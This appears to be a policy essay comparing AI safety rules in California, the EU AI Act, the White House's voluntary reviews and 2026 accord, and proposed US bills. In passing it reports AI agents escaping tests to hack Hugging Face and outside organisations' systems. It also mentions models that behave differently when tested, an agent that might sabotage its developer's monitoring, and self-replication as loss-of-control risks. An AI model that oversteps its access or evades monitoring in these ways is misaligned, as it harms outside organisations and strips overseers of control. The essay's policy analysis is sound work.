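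David Sacks objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and so help the richest companies. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models, which he associated with 10^27 operations. Kaplan's statement four days later suggested that the gap was smaller, at least for Anthropic. The worry about small companies is still reasonable, but legislators can address it by adding a second condition, as SB 53 does by reserving its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

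Revenue is easy to check but a poor guide to danger. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no revenue could train a very powerful model and still escape the heavier duties. A test based on AI research spending would cover that start-up, as well as a company that trains many efficient models below the compute threshold. Accountants could check the total, though companies would argue about which costs count as research.

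Tests of a model's capabilities come closest to measuring the risk itself, which is what Newsom asked for in his veto. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider capabilities and how much AI speeds up research. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The Hugging Face hack took place during a test of hacking ability, so the harm occurred before the result was available. Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan finds it useful for forecasting a model's strength, but it leaves out everything the model learns from reinforcement learning.

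These measures work better together than separately. A low compute threshold or a spending test could determine which companies must monitor and test their models from the start of training, and the results of testing the models could determine which ones need stricter safeguards. SB 53 allows for such a change by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this.

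## The European Union's rules for models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model on the European market, including OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the French developer Mistral.

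### How a law about uses came to cover models

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as choosing job applicants, and left most of the rest alone. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. According to Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, the same model can write code, give medical advice or generate images, which makes it hard to say who should be responsible for the result. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can test the tool but can't inspect how the developer trained the model.

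EU legislators were working on rules for general-purpose AI before the public warnings of 2023. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied since 2021 for the AI Act to cover general-purpose systems, and national governments added them to their draft in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act responded to the pause letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. They promised rules for such models, and Parliament voted for some in June. The letter was therefore not the reason the Act covers general-purpose models, but it may have made stricter rules for the most powerful models easier to defend.

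Companies and some governments resisted. That June more than 150 executives, from firms including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned that Parliament's version would damage Europe's competitiveness. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for the models with codes of conduct, which would at first carry no penalties. They argued that the danger lies in how people use AI, not in the technology itself. France also had a promising start-up to protect, Mistral, as did Germany, Aleph Alpha. In the same month OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, said this showed that Europe could not rely on voluntary agreements.

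On 8 December 2023, the negotiators reached a compromise that put light duties on all developers of general-purpose models and heavy duties only on those with the most advanced models. France, Germany and Italy got a code, but one backed by fines. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples of systemic risk from the Act's preamble: easier development of chemical or biological weapons, "unintended issues of control" over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. Parliament and the governments had listed loss of control alongside harms AI already causes, which is some evidence against the distraction hypothesis.

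### The duties in Articles 51 to 55

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which means that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training the model took more than 10^25 operations, a figure that developers can estimate in advance. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission can consider the model's test results, number of users and access to tools, and it says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when the model underlies AI agents.

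The Commission can designate models below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. This partly answers Newsom's objection that such a threshold misses dangerous smaller models, although the Commission has to notice such a model first. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the developer may rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses none. Articles 53 and 54 apply to general-purpose models more widely. Developers must document how a model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and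 those outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

*Article 55* adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- **Evaluation:** developers must test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- **Mitigation:** they must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise while they are developing the model.
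- **Incident reporting:** they must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
- **Security:** they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

Developers can release a model without anyone's approval, so these rules are not a licensing system. But the duty to mitigate risk goes further than SB 53, which requires a large developer to keep its own promises but doesn't require those promises to reduce the risk. The Act's weakness is that "assess and mitigate" is vague, and the drafters left the details to a code of practice.

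### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, and Bengio, one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, helped lead the work on the safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* notes that the Commission accepts the Code as a way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it meets the same legal duties.

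Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that the Code also treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

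A signatory first writes a safety framework, in which it defines levels of risk and says which it would accept. It then tests the model, usually with the help of outside evaluators, and compares the results with those levels. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report with its reasoning. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each company must also assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance that the arrangement works.

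As in California, the company decides what level of risk is acceptable, but in the EU a regulator sees the full argument before release and can challenge it. Signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where these are needed to reduce the risk.

The Code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
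|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The second row matters for the Hugging Face hack. California's officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the hack, partly because it injured nobody. OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the hack was reportable in Europe, but that future incidents may not be. For example, an agent's sabotage of its own developer's monitoring could fall outside the rules, since it might do no harm outside the company and breach nobody else's security.

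By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole Code. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers did not sign either.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year and depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes how OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model, and how Anthropic, which was under pressure to do the same with its Mythos model, turned down a meeting with members of Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June 2026, after months of requests.

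Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and tell a developer to reduce a risk. Sources disagree about whether it can also keep a model off the market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* says it can. The technology lawyer Barry Scannell told MLex (2026) it can't, and that even if it could, people might still find the model on the internet.

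The Act's wording explains the disagreement. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that refuses can be fined. Scannell is therefore right that fines are the limit of the AI Office's power, but a company that ignored such a request would be breaking the law.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is

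0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion,

or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. Below a turnover of €500 million the €15 million ceiling is the higher one, so a start-up with €50 million in revenue could in principle lose 30% of it.

Even a fine of $1.5 billion may be too small to stop a reckless release. The judgment-proof company in the earlier example expected to gain $4.5 billion from a release that would cost society $10 billion on average. If it were certain to pay the fine, it would still expect to gain $3 billion. Losing the European market would probably cost it more than the fine, so a request to withdraw the model might deter it better, if the company expected to obey.

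The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the enforcers and that people working with AI developers can report violations through a secure channel. Unlike the protections in SB 53, this channel is not limited to safety staff, so Coxon could have used it.

### The first test

Just before the Commission gained its powers, the public learned of the Hugging Face hack and of three intrusions by Anthropic's Claude into outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public, according to an official cited in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters report of 31 July.

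In August the Commission used its new powers for the first time to demand information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies received requests, according to MLex. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests to developers of advanced models covered evaluation by outsiders, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether companies test models in environments the models can't break out of.

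Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), citing a Reuters report of 4 December that in turn cites Bloomberg, says that Anthropic and OpenAI can expect investigations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission could open them in December or delay the decision until January, and that it also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Nobody has yet formally accused either company of breaking the Act, and it is unclear whether the Act covered what they were doing.

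### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the agents got out, so the Act did not apply if the exemption is read broadly. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applied in October, and lawyers have offered at least three reasons to read the exemption more narrowly.

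The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That is sensible policy, but the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather reliable data. OpenAI did not mean to test its agents on Hugging Face, so an accidental escape fits the definition poorly.

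The duties also follow a model through its whole life, which the Commission counts from the large pre-training run, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). A company that later sells a model would therefore have to answer for how it handled the model before the sale. This might reach OpenAI's flagship model Sol, which took part in the hack. It doesn't help with models that a company never sells. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the hack.

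The most ambitious argument is that a company can put a model on the market, in the legal sense, without selling it. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, builds it in three steps:

1. The Act covers anyone who puts an AI system into service, and the definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
2. An agent is a system in this sense, because it combines a model with tools and permissions.
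3. The Act's preamble says that when a developer builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

A company whose European staff used an unreleased agent to write code would therefore have to meet the Article 55 obligations for the agent's underlying model. The Commission leans toward this view, telling MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would assess each incident separately.

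Pistillo also addresses a second exemption, in Article 2(6), for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. He draws an analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research, done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, from research meant to develop a product. By this analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific research, but using a powerful model to build its successor would be product development and so covered by the Act. A court could instead draw an analogy with EU data-protection law, which Pistillo notes interprets scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work.

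His argument is strongest for agents that staff use every day and weakest for this case, since he accepts that testing before any internal use is probably exempt. Much may therefore depend on whether OpenAI's staff were already using the research model for other work when the test began. He also concedes that "placing on the market" doesn't naturally suggest internal use, and that nobody knows how courts will interpret "in the Union". A company might avoid this part of the Act by keeping a model away from its European offices. The Act also covers systems whose output someone uses in the EU, but Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) calls that provision difficult.

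The dispute matters most for recursive self-improvement. On the broad reading of the exemption, a company could keep its strongest model private, use it to build the next one and have no obligations under the Act until it released a model. It could lose control of a model before then. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the risk begins with "technological availability", not with release. He thinks case-by-case decisions leave companies without legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the broad reading were right.

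The Commission can't settle the question alone. Its guidelines are not binding, as the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. One way to get an answer would be for OpenAI or Anthropic to challenge a fine in court, though that could take years.

### Cost, competitiveness and the delay of 2026

Companies object that the rules cost too much and put Europe at a disadvantage. By a rough calculation, the cost would mainly hurt small companies. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. Ten specialists in testing and compliance at $200,000 each would add $2 million a year. That is trivial for OpenAI, but it is a seventh of the training cost for a start-up that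 has just crossed the threshold.

The argument about competitiveness is weaker, because American and Chinese companies must follow the same rules when they sell in Europe. The rules could still harm Europeans if foreign developers withheld their models. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he retracted the statement within days. In August 2026, OpenAI told The Next Web that it had "collaborated closely" with the Commission, and Google promised to meet all applicable rules.

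Industry's complaint about timing had more substance. The Commission published the Code only three weeks before the new duties began. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back* describes companies facing these duties shortly after the guidance on them appeared. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused to delay the rules for models, but that November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to simplify the Act.

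The amendments, adopted in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Dutton (2026) warned companies in *The EU AI Act deadline has moved, but data lineage can’t wait* that this gave them less time than it seemed. The official text of July 2026 shows no change to Article 51. The delay therefore applied to the part of the law that dates from 2021, while enforcement of the rules that France, Germany and Italy had opposed began on schedule. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, but companies replace their best models so quickly that this exception covers few models that still matter.

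The American government may be a bigger obstacle to enforcement than the companies. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under its separate law on digital markets, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act could provoke the same response, and tariffs would hurt European carmakers and other exporters.

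## The White House's voluntary reviews and safety accord of 2026

California and the European Union regulate AI developers by law, whereas President Trump's administration preferred voluntary agreements. On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered officials to arrange voluntary government reviews of powerful models before release. On 29 September, he signed an accord on safety controls with executives of six AI companies.

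### The order of 2 June

The June order came three months before Coxon's resignation and was mainly about hacking. In April Anthropic had announced that it would limit access to its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. The announcement alarmed officials in an administration that had tried to minimise regulation, according to *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. Lennett (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that in May the White House had already invited leading AI executives when it abruptly postponed a nearly identical order.

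Trump worried that the order would hold back American companies in competition with China. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the May draft would have asked developers to share their models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The version that Trump signed 12 days later reduced the limit to 30 days.

The text of the order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a review in four steps:

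1. Government agencies develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, decides which models are above the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask about a model while they are still building it.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
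4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The order places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. News reports often described them as a wait before public release. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Only Congress could create such a requirement, as the MONITOR Act would.

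The NSA classifies models by what they can do, which is what Newsom had wanted when he vetoed SB 1047. Its tests could therefore cover an efficiently trained model that falls below California's compute threshold. But they measure only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that deceived its developer, would not be reviewed unless it also had strong cyber capabilities. The review also starts too late to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face hack, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its models.

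### Rules that the public can't read

Officials finished the detailed framework for the reviews by the deadline in early August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But the White House decided not to publish the framework, and it was still secret in mid-October, when Conner wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

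Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers "closed-source" models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose risks to national security. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art", and it leaves out open models. Excluding them is practical, since no government can limit early access to a model that anyone can download. But a developer could avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, and nobody can undo such a release.

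The NSA has good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. If it published them, foreign governments would learn what it looks for, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. These reasons don't apply to the rules about who must be consulted, how long a review takes and who gets early access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy, and quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who wanted oversight to belong to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups also called for publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy helps the large companies that have read the rules.

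### Are the reviews voluntary in practice?

In July the administration started dictating which companies and organisations could use the newest models, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own early users. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6 at its release. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

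The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the system "voluntary" in name only. It argues that Trump now determines what standards models must meet, who gets early access to the models and when companies may release them, all without authority from Congress. Conner likewise describes the reviews as de facto licensing.

The CNBC report supports the claim about early access fairly well. The evidence that Trump controls when models are released is weaker, because restricting who can use a model first is different from forbidding its release. No law punishes a developer for refusing a review, so the system isn't licensing in the strict sense. The best test would be how the government responded if a company released a covered model against its wishes.

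Companies still have strong reasons to agree. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise that companies that refuse may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. This is the lawyers' prediction of how officials will behave, but Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department has already shown how much a quarrel with the government can hurt a company.

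An informal system can be worse for a company than licensing. A licence applicant can usually read the criteria and challenge a refusal in court, but a company that holds back a model at an official's request has no formal refusal to challenge. The June order, like most executive orders, also creates no enforceable rights. An informal system protects the public less than licensing would, too, because a determined company can still release its model.

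White House involvement increases the risk that officials will use the reviews for political purposes. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that CAISI staff reported informally to a White House office, although the centre is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. By then, the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

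### The accord of 29 September

The new name follows another order that Trump signed on 29 September, telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The order could confuse the debate about a ban on superintelligence, since the government now uses almost the same word for all AI, including simple tools such as spam filters.

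On the same day Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei of Anthropic, Musk for xAI (which is part of SpaceX), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia: Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

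- **Internal controls** that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release. They must cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment of the controls.
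- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

The accord is much broader than the June order, whose reviews did not cover alignment and began shortly before a model's release. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that turning the promises into law may eventually make sense. For now, Trump told reporters, the accord is "morally binding" and AI companies should police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

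Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes him saying its purpose is to keep America ahead and protect Americans' interests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of his deputies is Emil Michael, the Defense Department official who warned against a "doom loop" after Coxon resigned.

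The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, so it should finish around mid-February 2027. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three kinds of risk. Two of them, cybersecurity and biosecurity, concern what people might do with AI. The third, "model control and accountability", is closer to the subject of the public warnings.

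### The deadlines agreed on 3 December

The accord had no dates until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed, and the right-hand column shows what they left open.

| Layer | Deadline | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
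| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | How much power it has |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | When the audit must end, and whether the public will see it |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens if it finds a breach |

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Existing law could still have some effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and California can enforce any of these promises that a large developer writes into its safety framework under SB 53.

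The companies may hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check. The accord's wording is a bigger problem. An auditor must assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends, so it could pass the audit with weak controls that worked as planned.

### Arguments for voluntary agreements

Voluntary agreements are quick to make. Officials completed the review framework about two months after the June order, and the companies signed the accord three weeks after Coxon's post. The EU began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models more than five years after the Act was first proposed.

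Agreements are also easier to revise than laws. The NSA can change its threshold whenever models improve, whereas California has kept a compute threshold that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below. A year of voluntary audits could ease the evidence dilemma by showing legislators what to require.

Another argument is that developers might be more willing to let officials examine unreleased models, and to admit that something went wrong, if doing so can't lead to a fine. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised this approach when the White House presented the accord. The approach works best for classified testing, where the government knows about threats that the companies don't, and the companies know their models.

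Competition with China was Trump's own reason for caution. If freely available models are only a few months behind the best American ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate, a 90-day review could use up much of the American lead in released products. The developer would lose sales and its customers would have to wait, but it could keep improving the model during the review and use it to build the next one, so the delay needn't slow its research.

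### Arguments against them

The main objection is that nobody can make a company keep its promise when doing so becomes expensive, which is when society most needs a rule. In the earlier example, a company expects to gain $4.5 billion by releasing a model that costs society $10 billion on average. If breaking a promise carries no penalty, it reduces that gain only by damaging the company's reputation. The accord therefore falls short of the binding standards that the coalition of advocacy groups had demanded two weeks earlier.

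Developers don't always need the threat of penalties to hold back. In the trust dilemma, two developers will both hold back if each can see the other doing so, and an accord could give them that assurance. But this accord doesn't ask anyone to slow down, and the companies don't have to publish their standards or audit results. They may learn something about each other's controls at their regular meetings, though each has an incentive to make its own sound better than they are.

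Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes a related complaint in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026). He objects that there is no common standard, so the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Two companies could both truthfully say they have internal controls, even if one tests whether its agents can escape from a sealed environment and the other checks only that someone has filled in a form about it.

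The companies also choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors falsely reported far fewer plants as meeting the limits, and the plants polluted less. Auditing AI is harder than measuring smoke, so auditors have more room to be lenient. The task force could remove much of the conflict of interest by assigning the auditors itself.

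The United States has had mixed results with such promises in AI. Levi and colleagues point out that the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers in 2023 to test their systems before release. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on how much public evidence they had given that they were keeping these commitments, and the average was about half the available points. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but the public has no way to tell.

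The accord also binds only its six signatories, which do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any start-up that might train a dangerous model next year. And a president can abandon the arrangement without asking Congress, just as Trump revoked Biden's order.

### Why the policy changed

New AI capabilities best explain the June order. Trump signed it two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and nearly everything in it concerns hacking and cyber defence. The September warnings came too late to influence it, and three years of earlier warnings about extinction had not stopped the administration from opposing regulation. Anthropic's announcement was also a warning of a kind, but it probably persuaded officials because it was about something the model could already do.

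The causes of the September accord are harder to separate. Its wording reflects the summer's incidents and contains nothing about extinction. The six signatories promised to stop models from entering other systems in unintended ways, which agents from three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had already done.

The timing suggests that the warnings explain the accord better than the incidents do. The public had known about the Hugging Face hack since July, yet on 4 September Trump was still answering questions about AI safety by talking about China. Coxon resigned four days later, company leaders called for a slower pace, and by 29 September Trump had signed. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico, which described the name change as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". But Anthropic disclosed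 a fourth intrusion by its models around 10 September, so the incidents may also have played a large role. Most likely, the incidents supplied the content of the accord and the warnings made it politically urgent.

Trump had resisted regulation throughout his second term, and in December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws. A voluntary accord let him respond to public alarm without giving up that position, and it gave the companies an answer to legislators who wanted binding rules. The warnings may therefore have led to a policy that many of the people who issued them consider inadequate.

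## The bills before the US Congress to test and block dangerous models

The companies that signed the White House accord can break their promises without paying a fine. Three proposals in Congress would change that. Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

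Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier proposal for mandatory federal testing, a 2025 bill by Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal. The bill would have required developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them. Congress did not pass it.

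The new sponsors give both the warnings and the incidents as their reasons. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer cites recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". Five days after Coxon's post, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing about an existential threat for years and that Congress had to heed the experts. Trahan's bill predates Coxon's warning but has since become stricter towards companies, at least in that it now leaves state laws alone.

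### How the three bills took shape

Trahan's bill began in June 2026 as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft she wrote with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The draft also covered energy, jobs and education. In July they introduced its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said the world had "far fewer skeptics" than a week earlier. News of the Hugging Face hack broke the same month.

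The July bill would have made developers write safety frameworks, publish a report on each new model and report incidents. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, licensed private organisations would have checked the developers, and the commerce secretary could have ordered a company to suspend or restrict a model, even one it used only internally. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, a supporter praises the bill for covering developers based on how much they spend on AI research. California's threshold is instead based on how much computation went into training a single model.

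Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, though the two are still talking. Her new version sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires the regulator to approve an advanced model before anyone can release it. The SAFE AI Act would have the government write safety standards and place its own evaluators inside AI companies.

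Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. The table compares the draft with the three current proposals.

| | Who tests the models | What can stop a release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
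| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent organisations | A government order | Stay in force |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Lack of approval | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet federal standards, or an order from the commerce secretary | Stay in force |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A court order, if the government proves an imminent catastrophic risk | Overridden if they govern frontier AI, with exceptions such as child safety |

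Private evaluators may be lenient if developers choose and pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that evaluators who certify themselves would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The July FRONTIER Act tried to prevent this by licensing evaluators. But PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, notes that it also gave licensed evaluators broad immunity from lawsuits, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. An evaluator that carelessly passed a dangerous model would therefore have paid no damages. The bill had a reason to grant immunity, since a small auditing firm could never insure itself against a catastrophe, but this left the threat of losing the licence as the only deterrent to careless audits.

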